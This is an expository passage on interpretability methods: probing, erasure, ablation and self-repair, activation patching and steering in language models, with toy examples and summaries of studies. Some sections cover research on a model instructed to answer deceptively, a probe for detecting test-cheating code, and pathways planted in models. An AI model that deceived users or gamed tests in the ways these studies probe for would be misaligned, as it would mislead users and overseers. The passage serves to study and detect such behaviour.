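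So far the model seems to use the stack top and ignore depth and distance, but it has to compute the attention link from something. An attention head turns each activation h into a query q = W_Q h and a key k = W_K h, and the weight it puts on an earlier token depends on the product of the current token's query and the earlier token's key. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, attention to the stack top fell by 0.78 with eight dimensions removed and by 0.89 with 32. The directions that had looked unused therefore seem to help create the one link the model needs. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from blocking the link, because Sharma and colleagues compared the result with the earlier erasure and not with removing random directions from the queries and keys, and because 32 dimensions is half the space.

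These results are compatible because they concern different places in the network. The probes used the final block's activations, and the erasure seems to have happened there too, after the attention link had taken effect. Erasure at that point can only test whether the output step needs depth or distance.

Even the stack top nearly failed this test, because erasing its direction from the residual stream had a far smaller effect than blocking the link. A researcher who had tried only erasure could have concluded that the model hardly uses the stack top, the variable it needs most. But the output step's only input is the final residual stream, so if the model still produces the right closing bracket after the erasure, some usable copy of the stack top must have survived.

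The result also depends on which behaviour is tested. A model can pair brackets correctly without knowing the depth. But in the training strings, a bracket must close once the maximum depth is reached, and a string can end only at depth zero. The model might use depth to predict closing brackets and string endings in these cases, and a test of accuracy on matched pairs would not detect that.

The link's location can also vary between training runs. One extra bracket model matched brackets just as well using its first layer. In a version of the experiment with English subjects and verbs, blocking one link in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four models, but the fourth required blocking both layers.

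### Arithmetic steps that the output does not read

Instead of deleting a variable, a researcher can patch in its value from another prompt and see whether the answer follows. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, did this with transformers trained to report one digit of a number N written in base B. D is the digit's position, counting from zero on the right. The answer is

y = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

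For example, with N = 345, B = 10 and D = 1, dividing 345 by 10 gives 34.5, which rounds down to 34, and dividing 34 by 10 leaves a remainder of 4. The models answered 99.83% of new problems correctly.

A model following the formula might first compute B^D, then the quotient N / B^D, and so on. Linear probes seemed to confirm this, but they also recovered these quantities from untrained networks, in some cases nearly as well. In the trained model, at the position in the prompt where D appears, probes recovered B^D almost perfectly and the quotient with an R² of 0.96 (1 would be perfect). Predicting the quotient directly from N, B and D with a linear formula gave an R² of only 0.50.

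Darade and Thorat then tested what information the output positions take from the D position. Attention carries this information in keys and values, so they replaced the keys and values at the D position with those from a donor prompt and changed nothing else. If the output positions were using the quotient from there, a donor with a different N or B should have changed the answer.

| What differs in the donor prompt | Original answer | Donor's answer |
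|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

The output positions use D from this place but not the quotient, although a probe can read the quotient there. This null result is more convincing than most because the swap does change the answer when D differs. The replacement values also come from real prompts, so the edit is less likely to have damaged the model.

The conclusion applies only to this route. N and B reach the output positions separately, and the model may well compute the quotient there. Darade and Thorat acknowledge that they did not work out how the output positions combine the three inputs.

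### Which parts of a truth probe matter?

Erasing a probe's direction does sometimes change behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, erasing the truth direction flipped 18.1% of answers. But a direction in a large model overlaps with many features, and the model may use only some of them. In the experiment, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, was told to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true. A sparse autoencoder then split its activations into 16,384 features.

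They ranked the features in two ways, by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's and by how much a small change in it would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". The top 100 features on each list had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer than one, and longer lists had more in common. Removing 16 shared features flipped 13% of answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random features. Removing 54 shared features flipped 27%. However, removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones.

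The researchers checked that the edits had not just broken the model. Every answer was still either "True" or "False", but this is weak evidence because a damaged model could easily print "False". Better evidence is that the 16 features most aligned with the probe made up 13.9% of the activation's length and the shared features only 5.7%, yet removing the shared features flipped about twice as many answers. The difference was smaller when the researchers chose the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half (12.2% against 8.5%).

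The probe was still a useful guide when combined with how active each feature was. Sixteen features chosen this way flipped 17.6% of answers, more than the shared set. Features that match the probe's direction but are barely active contribute little to either the probe or the model, so a list based on the probe's weights alone can mislead.

Removing the shared features also did not make the model honest. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and four changed the other way, while accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, which partly explains the imbalance, but 12% of its "True" answers changed, compared with 4% of its "False" answers. The features seem to push the model towards saying "True", whether or not that is correct.

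The approach also depends on the autoencoder capturing what the probe reads. For a second probe, which detects code written to cheat on tests, the autoencoder's reconstruction kept only 26% of the probe's signal. Removing features changed the probe's classification of the reconstruction about a third of the time but almost never changed its classification of the real activations, so that experiment could not show which features mattered.

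### Steering along the probe's direction

Researchers can also steer a model along a probe's direction and check whether the output changes as the probe's reading implies. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, did this with six Pythia models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters, using eight versions of each saved throughout training. Probes could read the target variable almost perfectly in all 48 versions, starting from step 1,000 of training. Xun then added the probe's direction, scaled to length one, and compared the resulting change in the model's preference for the right answer with the change caused by random directions of the same length.

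In 43 of the 48 versions, the probe's direction had no more effect than a random one. It made the answers worse in four versions, all within the first 2,000 steps, and better in one. Chance would put about two of the 48 outside the range that Xun counted as null, so the one improvement is weak evidence of a real effect. Xun concluded that the models represent the variable more and more strongly during training, while their output depends on it less and less.

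Some of the null results are unsurprising. At step 1,000 the 12-billion-parameter model's own output barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so there was little behaviour to steer. By the end of training the output distinguished them well, but steering still had no effect. Xun also tried other steering strengths and found no effect, which makes it less likely that the steering was too weak.

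More seriously, the best direction for reading a variable can be a poor one for changing it. Marks and Tegmark (2023) explained why in *The Geometry of Truth*, which studies how Llama 2 models represent true and false statements. Linear probes are usually trained with logistic regression, which looks for the direction that best separates the two classes. If another feature overlaps with truth, the probe tilts away from the truth direction to cancel that feature out.

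A small example shows how far this can go. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let c be some unrelated feature that varies a lot and averages zero. Suppose the activation consists of two numbers:

(t + c, c)

A probe can recover t exactly by subtracting the right number from the left, so its direction is (1, −1). The right number has no information about t, and subtracting it only cancels c. Suppose the later layers add the two numbers, making the output t + 2c. The output relies on t, because changing a statement from false to true raises the output by 2. But steering along (1, −1) raises the left number and lowers the right one by the same amount, so the output stays the same at any steering strength.

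Marks and Tegmark instead subtracted the average activation of the false statements from the average of the true ones. Here that gives (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0), and adding it raises the output by 2, just as changing t would. In their experiments, probes built this way were about as accurate as logistic regression probes, and their directions affected the models' outputs more than the logistic regression directions did.

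The example also explains why mean projection can work better than INLP. Erasing (1, −1) leaves the sum of the two numbers unchanged, so the output would wrongly appear not to depend on t. Because t would still be partly readable, INLP would then remove a second direction, which would also delete c. Mean projection finds the direction (1, 0), and erasing it removes t and leaves c unchanged.

Real probes can be just as arbitrary. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, logistic-regression probes stayed at least 98% accurate as the penalty on large weights varied. But between the two most different settings, the lists of the 30 features with the largest weights had an overlap of only 0.07, where 1 would mean identical lists. Many directions can read a variable equally well, and nothing in the probe's training favours the one the model uses.

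Xun trained the probes with logistic regression, so the 43 null results show only that these directions don't steer the Pythia models. That is a useful warning for anyone who plans to control a model with a probe's direction, but it doesn't show that the output doesn't depend on the variable. To support that claim, Xun would have to get the same result with the difference between averages, or erase the variable thoroughly and find that the answers stayed the same.

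## What does removing part of a model show about what it relies on?

Erasing a probe's direction deletes one piece of information. Researchers can also remove a part of the model, such as an attention head or a whole layer, and see what the model can no longer do. The result can mislead in two ways. The model may keep a behaviour after losing the part that produced it, because other parts compensate. It may also lose a behaviour that never depended on the part, because the removal disrupted later computations.

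### Backup heads and self-repair

The best-known example of repair comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 144 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They traced the behaviour to 26 heads. Three of these, the name movers, attend to the right name and copy it to the output. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, other heads that normally did little of this copying, which they called backup name movers, began copying the name instead.

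*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the backups work, using the gap between the logits of the two names. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it converts scores to probabilities. Removing all three name movers lowered the gap only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight known backups roughly tripled their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Someone who looked only at the small drop in the gap would wrongly conclude that the name movers hardly matter. Removing the backups along with the name movers did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals added together.

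Measuring repair requires separating what a head contributes itself from everything that happens when it is gone. Because the residual stream is a sum, the logit of the correct token is approximately a sum too:

logit = DE(1) + DE(2) + … + constant

DE(i), the direct effect of component i, is the amount that component adds to the correct token's score. The total effect of an ablation is the change in the logit once all the later components have responded. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the two changes:

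self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE(head)

For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model, using 1,209 factual prompts. In many cases a later attention layer then contributed more, which they called the Hydra effect. In the middle layers, all the later changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text and found similar compensation, called self-repair, in several families of models. Self-repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the later components overcorrected so much that removing a head improved the prediction.

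### What causes the repair?

Wang and colleagues had suspected that redundancy came from dropout, a training method that favors it by randomly switching off parts of a network. But DeepMind did not use dropout to train the model that McGrath and colleagues studied.

Some repair needs no backup at all. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number S, which is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more. If nothing else responds, the change is

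Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE(head)

Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect explains up to about 30% of self-repair on average, though they treat the figure as rough.

Other repair comes from components that counteract the head. Some neurons in late layers lower the logit of a token that earlier layers raised. If a head adds x to the logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons can account for much of this repair. In one Llama model, the strongest compensating neuron often made up for 10% of a head's direct effect, although its layer has 11,008 neurons.

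A more speculative explanation is that several heads can do the same job, and the earliest one usually does it and leaves a signal that it is done. In support of this, Rushing and Nanda report that GPT-2's backup name movers copy names in ordinary text, and that they also copied them in the test sentences when given the activations that the name movers normally receive.

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the preference for the right answer. Instead of deleting this signal, Ahmad and colleagues changed it in steps, from its normal value (λ = 1) through a neutral midpoint (λ = 0) to its value for the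 opposite answer (λ = −1). At each step they measured how much later directions contributed to the right answer. The contributions roughly followed straight lines:

E(λ) = own + γλ

A backup that activates only after a failure would contribute a constant amount until the signal became weak enough, and then more. A straight line means that the direction always responds to the signal, including in the intact model. Of 81 directions, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, meaning that they contributed more as the signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 directions counterweights and conclude that ablation reveals a response that was already there.

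The evidence comes mainly from one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions for their connection with words about truth, so the proportion of counterweights may be different elsewhere. "Counterweight" also covers both directions that oppose the answer and then oppose it less after a removal, and directions that already help and then help more. GPT-2's backups seem to be the second kind, since they contributed 0.57 before anyone removed the name movers. Gong and colleagues' term for them, "dormant", is too strong, and in their own data the backups respond gradually as more name movers are removed.

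Both kinds of response can occur together. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), removing ten of Pythia-410M's retrieval heads (heads that fetch information from earlier in the prompt) one at a time increased the backups' contribution. It also weakened the heads that suppress copying, until they had almost stopped suppressing it.

### Was the repaired part still the one in use?

If a behaviour survives an ablation, whether the model relied on the removed part depends on what the other parts were doing before the ablation. Philosophers distinguish overdetermination from preemption. In overdetermination, two causes both act and either would be enough, as when Mueller's two rocks hit a bottle together. In preemption, one rock breaks the bottle a moment before the other would have. The first rock is still the cause, even though the bottle would have broken without it.

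A small model from McGrath and colleagues shows why neither kind of effect alone is enough to tell whether a model relies on a part. Its output is x + f, where x is the part under study, normally equal to 1, and f is a later part that can respond to x.

| Case | x in the intact run | f in the intact run | Output | f after x is removed | Output after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
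| Self-repair | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In both erasure and self-repair, x has a direct effect of 1, and removing it leaves the output unchanged. The cases differ in what f contributes in the intact run. With erasure, f is already cancelling x, so the output does not rely on x and the ablation correctly shows no reliance. With self-repair, x produces the output and f takes over only after x is removed. This is preemption, and the ablation misses the output's reliance on x. If f had instead been supplying the full output alongside x, and the output could not exceed 1, the case would be overdetermination and the output would rely on the pair.

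Real components usually fall in between. If a neuron cancels 70% of a head's contribution, the head's real effect on the output is the remaining 30%, so its direct effect overstates its importance. If a backup instead replaces 70% of the contribution when the head is removed, the ablation understates the head's importance. Ahmad and colleagues' result therefore affects how much we should think ablations have underestimated what models rely on. The more of the repair that comes from opposing parts cancelling less, the smaller the underestimate.

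To measure reliance on a part that has backups, researchers can remove it while holding the backups at the values they had in the intact run. Removing the name movers alone shrank the gap between the names by 0.28. When Gong and colleagues also held the backups fixed, the gap shrank by a further 0.57, making the total drop about three times as large. When they instead held eight heads chosen by their own method, the further drop was 0.90, so the original list of backups probably left out some heads that help.

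So GPT-2 relies on its name movers to complete these sentences, in the sense that they contribute much of the result. But deleting them would be a poor way to stop it from completing the sentences, because the backups would preserve most of the behaviour.

### Removing several parts at once

When researchers ablate two components together, the useful quantity is the interaction:

I(a, b) = effect of removing both − effect of removing a − effect of removing b

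If two components contribute independently, the effect of removing both minus the effects of removing each alone is zero. For signals A and B in the four-signal network, it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, which is few enough to test. But the three name movers and eight backups are one of about nine quadrillion sets of eleven heads, and there are about 2 × 10^43 sets of all sizes combined. Larger models have more heads, and researchers often want to test neurons or features, which are far more numerous.

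In cases of preemption, Mueller suggests a shortcut, which is to remove the component already identified and then look for others that have started to matter. Mueller also says that an ordinary ablation would find the main component, but this is true only if the backup only partly compensates, because with a perfect backup, removing either component alone would not change the model's output.

Gong and colleagues turned this shortcut into a score for each candidate u, given a set S that has already been identified:

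score(u) = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S present

The computation needed grows with the number of candidates, not the number of combinations. Gong and colleagues also proved that the extra step is sometimes unavoidable. They constructed a case where a dormant backup and a useless component have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when ablated alone, so no score based only on these measurements in the intact model can distinguish them.

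On GPT-2's name task, the new score ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. This result depended on removing the name movers first. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than guessing. But across 12 tests covering four mechanisms, the score's rank agreement with measured repair averaged only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect. The method also requires knowing which set of components to remove first. If several components are each enough to produce a behaviour, removing them one at a time doesn't reveal that set.

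### When removal does other damage

Removing more parts of a model makes it more likely that a failure comes from general disruption. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways that replacing a component's value can harm a model. Deletion removes information the model needed. Spoofing supplies misleading information, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or put the model in a state that never occurred in training.

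Four common ways to replace a component's value differ mainly in how much spoofing they cause. Zero ablation replaces the value with 0, mean ablation with its average, and resample ablation with its value on another input chosen at random. Li and Janson's optimal ablation uses the constant that changes the model's output least on average over the test inputs.

Suppose a component's value, a, is equally likely to be 6, 8, 12 or 14, and the rest of the network computes |a − 10|. The normal outputs are 4, 2, 2 and 4. The table gives the average squared difference between the normal output and the output after each ablation.

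| Ablation | Replacement value | Output | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Mean | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Resample | 6, 8, 12 or 14 at random | 2 or 4 | 2 |
| Optimal | 7 or 13 | 3 | 1 |

Every method removes the information about whether the output should be 2 or 4. The best guess without it is 3, which has an error of 1, so any error above 1 comes from the replacement value. Zero and mean ablation produce outputs that never occur normally. Resampling produces normal outputs, but they are wrong half the time.

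On GPT-2's name task, optimal ablation of the median component had 11% of the effect of zero ablation, 18% of the effect of resample ablation and 33% of the effect of mean ablation. By Li and Janson's reasoning, most of the effect the usual methods measured was spoofing. Resample ablation did more harm than mean ablation here, the opposite of the example, so neither always does less harm.

Zero ablation can even reverse a signal instead of removing it. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 for true statements and 1 for false ones. The neutral value is the midpoint, 2, so setting the neuron to 0 pushes it past its normal value for a false statement. For a true statement, this is λ = −2 on Ahmad and colleagues' scale, which is a strong push towards the wrong answer.

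Optimal ablation can make the opposite mistake and understate how much a model relies on a component. A constant fitted to the test inputs can preserve any information that is the same in all of them. In the name task, one name always appears twice, so a component that signals the repetition might have nearly the same value every time. Replacing it with a constant would then do little harm, even if the model relies on the signal. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their averages from sentences with three different names.

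Neuroscientists have run into both kinds of error. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (2016), Katz, Yates and colleagues trained monkeys to judge the direction of moving dots. Neurons in a brain area called LIP track the developing decision, but silencing them with a drug left the monkeys' decisions largely intact. Jeurissen and colleagues (2022) later found that silencing LIP did bias decisions at first, but that the bias faded while the neurons were still silent, which suggests that other areas compensated. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues found the opposite problem. Briefly silencing a rat's motor cortex disrupted a learned lever-pressing skill, but rats with permanent damage to the same area could still perform it after recovering. The sudden loss of input had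 apparently disturbed other regions that could support the skill without motor cortex. Ablation in a language model resembles the brief silencing, because the weights stay fixed and the rest of the network cannot adapt.

### Which heads do models use to learn from examples?

Careful ablations have changed a widely accepted account of in-context learning, a model's ability to do a new task from examples in its prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that the ability comes mainly from induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. Later work found a second candidate, heads that produce function vectors, which are directions that represent a task. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two kinds of heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

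Yin and Steinhardt scored each head for induction and for its contribution to function vectors. They then ablated the highest-scoring heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, so the initial results agreed with the older account. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so removing many induction heads also removed some function-vector heads.

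To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The gap between the two effects grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds of heads mattered about equally.

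The choice of behaviour explained much of the disagreement. The 2022 work had measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models got larger. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* also notes that ablating most other heads raised the score, possibly because a model that has become worse at ordinary prediction has more room to improve with context. An ablation can therefore appear to improve an ability by damaging something else.

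Yin and Steinhardt give strong evidence that larger models rely on function-vector heads to learn from examples, but weaker evidence that these models do not rely on induction heads. When the induction heads were removed, the function-vector heads left in place might have compensated for them. Removing the function-vector heads first, then testing whether the induction heads had become more important, would check this. Rushing and Nanda report that induction heads do not seem to be self-repaired, which suggests that such compensation is not the explanation, but they call this observation anecdotal.

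Strengthening a mechanism in training does not necessarily make a model rely on it more. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models of up to a billion parameters on ordinary text, with or without short copying exercises mixed in. The exercises increased induction activity but did not consistently improve learning from examples. Removing the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores hurt performance more than removing random heads, and the relative drop was largest in the models trained only on ordinary text. Sabry and Belz conclude that the exercises spread induction over more heads, making each one less necessary. But the result could also occur if the models trained with the exercises used induction less. Removing progressively more induction heads would help tell these explanations apart, because if the work were spread over more heads,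 performance would still drop once enough of them were removed.

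## If steering or patching changes the output, was the model already using that route?

Patching and steering put new activations into a model, so they can show that a component's state is enough to change the output even when backups would hide the effect of removing the component through ablation. But the new activations may change the output by opening a route that the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs.

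### Patching in two directions

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations. They then run it on the other prompt while replacing one component's activation with the saved value, and measure how far the answer moves from one city towards the other.

Usually one prompt is "clean", meaning that it produces the behaviour, and the other is "corrupted". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run, or denoising, tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run, or noising, tests whether the clean state is necessary to maintain it. The results can be opposite, depending on whether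 the behaviour needs both of two components or only one of them:

| The behaviour needs | Restore one component in the corrupted run | Corrupt one component in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both components | No effect | Behaviour lost |
| Either component | Behaviour restored | No effect |

Signals A and B in the four-signal network belong in the bottom row, since either is enough to produce the output.

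A component can also pass the sufficiency test without having computed anything. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head brings "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. When both words are replaced with random ones, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its clean activation already reflects the information the head moved. Restoring the head alone does not, because "Peace" is still missing.

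The choice of prompts limits what patching can find. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre finds components that deal with the landmark, while swapping the English sentence for an Italian one finds components that deal with the language. Neither swap finds components that behave the same way on the original and swapped prompts, even if the answer depends on them.

### Steering shows that a lever exists

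Patching a whole component gives it an activation that it really has on some input. In the four-signal network, signal D is dormant on ordinary inputs, so copying it from one ordinary run to another correctly has no effect. Steering D to 1 raises the output, which shows that D is connected to the output but doesn't show how often ordinary inputs switch D on, if they ever do.

Steering often pushes a large model's activations far beyond their natural values. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, cite experiments that multiply a feature's value by up to 15. Strong interventions can also damage the text. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, found that interventions using sparse autoencoders, probes and similar tools often made a model's output less coherent,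 and that prompting worked better. An effect that appears only under such strong steering is weak evidence about how the model normally works.

A patch can still combine values that each occur on ordinary inputs but never occur together. Suppose the four-signal network also had a part that computes max(0, A − B). A and B are always equal on ordinary inputs, so this part always outputs 0 on them. Copying only A from a run with the cue into a run without it sets A to 1 while B stays at 0, so the part outputs 1. Any effect the part then has on the output is caused by the patch.

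### How a patch can wake a dormant pathway

Researchers often patch along a single direction instead of replacing a component's whole activation. If v is a direction of length one, patching from activation h(A) into activation h(B) gives

h′ = h(B) + (v · h(A) − v · h(B))v

The patched activation has the same component along v as h(A) and otherwise matches h(B). *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this can create an effect that neither h(A) nor h(B) would have had.

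Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (x, 0), and the output is the second number. The output is then always 0, whatever x is. Now patch from x = 1 into x = 0 along v = (1, 1)/√2:

h′ = (0, 0) + (1/√2 − 0) × (1, 1)/√2 = (½, ½)

Patching along v raises the output from 0 to ½ because it takes the difference in the first number between the two inputs and writes half of it into the second. The first number is disconnected from the output, so patching it alone gives (1, 0) and leaves the output at 0. Copying the whole activation does the same. The second number is connected to the output but is 0 in both runs, so patching it alone changes nothing. The rise to ½ therefore doesn't show that v normally carries x to the output.

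Ablating the direction doesn't expose the problem. Removing v from (1, 0) leaves (½, −½), so the output falls from 0 to −½. Both interventions change the output, even though it never depends on x in normal use.

In an example from Makelov and colleagues, a network turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The natural route is therefore through the third number. Patching that number from an input x′ into an input x changes the output from x to x′. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same effect without touching the third number, so you can't tell from the output alone which direction the network uses.

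They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the name task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write information about which name came first, and the name movers use it in later layers. The perceptron in layer 8 lies between them, but earlier work had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues searched for directions with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find one that changes the output as intended when patched. The table gives the share of the logit gap between the right and wrong names that each patch removed. A share above 100% means the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

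| What they patched | Layer 8 perceptron | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part can be computed exactly for the perceptron, because at least 2,304 of its 3,072 internal dimensions have no effect on its output. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues approximated it as the part that does not affect the name movers' queries. The residual stream direction passes both checks, but the perceptron direction loses most of its effect when the disconnected part is removed, and copying the whole perceptron activation slightly helps the right name.

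Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction even after replacing the perceptron's weights with random ones. They also found similar directions for factual recall in a larger GPT-2 model, and showed that patching along them is closely related to a common method of editing facts. This helps explain why researchers can edit a fact in a layer that does not seem to store it.

### Is this an illusion?

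Makelov and colleagues called the effect an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group had developed DAS, objected to the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agreed that such directions are probably common but considered them an ordinary part of how networks represent information.

They also showed that removing a direction's disconnected part can make a genuine route look illusory. In the three-number network, the part of the third number's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). With x = 1 and x′ = 5, patching the full direction gives 5, but patching only this part gives 1.8, or 20% of the effect. The same calculation for the supposedly illusory direction leaves 40%, so the genuine route does worse on the test. If the shortened directions are instead rescaled to length one, as in Makelov and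 colleagues' experiments, both give 5, so the test cannot identify the genuine route in this network with or without rescaling.

The GPT-2 evidence is also disputed. Patching the perceptron direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that circuits often combine several components, and that three components with this much effect would together reliably change the answer. Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual recall experiment is harder to answer. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it might not work for any others.

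The two groups largely agree about where GPT-2 keeps the information. In their own experiments, Wu and colleagues found that patching a residual stream direction switched the answer about 70% of the time, compared with 4% for the perceptron. The remaining dispute is about how to describe the perceptron direction. In the two-number example,

(x, 0) = (x/2)(1, 1) + (x/2)(1, −1)

so one could also say that two directions carry x to the output and exactly cancel. Makelov and colleagues think real cancellation is unlikely to be so common, especially since the effect appears even with random weights. But neither description makes the patch evidence that GPT-2 relies on the perceptron for name position, because the perceptron's natural variation barely affects the answer. For someone trying to control or attack the model, a dormant pathway is still a usable one.

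### Activations the model never produces

Grant and colleagues found that three common methods produce activations outside a model's natural distribution: DAS, adding the average difference between two classes, and replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. Geometry makes this likely. If a class's activations fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of one activation with the second coordinate of another can give a point √2 × r from the centre.

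This is harmless if later layers ignore the change, but not if it activates something that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues give an example with three units, where the network chooses class A if any of them is active. Natural inputs from class A activate the first or second unit, and no natural input activates the third. Adding the average difference between the classes to two inputs from class B makes the network choose A for both. The first unit becomes active for one input, as it could on a natural input, but only the third becomes active for the other. Someone who looked only at the outputs would count both as successes for the same mechanism.

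To test whether researchers can detect such cases, Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The models had to choose between "he" and "she", or between a singular and a plural verb. The pathways stayed off on every test prompt unless an intervention pushed later activations outside their natural range. Disabling the pathways then showed which successful interventions had depended on them.

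Measuring how far an edited activation was from natural ones did not reliably identify successes that depended on a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, two such measures scored 0.21 to 0.46 at picking them out, where 0.5 is guessing. The scores were below 0.5 because the edited activations in these successes were usually closer to natural ones than those in genuine successes. Liu and Chen suggest that the planted pathways let small edits change the answer, while the natural route often needed larger edits.

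A better test was to repeat the intervention while keeping each later perceptron neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer. If the effect shrank, it had depended on activity outside that range. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual. A refinement that also compared combinations of neurons helped in only some cases.

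When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted out-of-range pathways, it often found them. On the pronoun task, 81–100% of its successes came mainly through these pathways. On the verb task, the share was at most about 7% in GPT-2, where the natural signal was strong, but up to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. A penalty for unnatural later activity cut the share on GPT-2's pronoun task from nearly 100% to under 5%.

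Planted pathways can't show how often such pathways occur naturally. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. But when Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the most obvious directions in Qwen, about 30% of its successes on the verb task depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. The 0.8% figure is also evidence only against out-of-range pathways, because the check rarely detects in-range ones. In the models with planted pathways, it caught 80–94% of the successes that used out-of-range pathways but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range ones.

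### Can a head's state carry a computation to another prompt?

Even a patch that uses natural values may move more than the researcher intends. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this with attention heads in three instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The tasks covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Quirke applied four tests:

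- **Necessity:** does setting the head's output to zero damage this task more than the others?
- **Decodability:** can a probe read task information from the head?
- **Same-prompt repair:** after the ablation, does restoring the head's original activation undo the damage?
- **Cross-prompt transfer:** does moving the activation into a prompt that requires a different operation make the model perform the original one?

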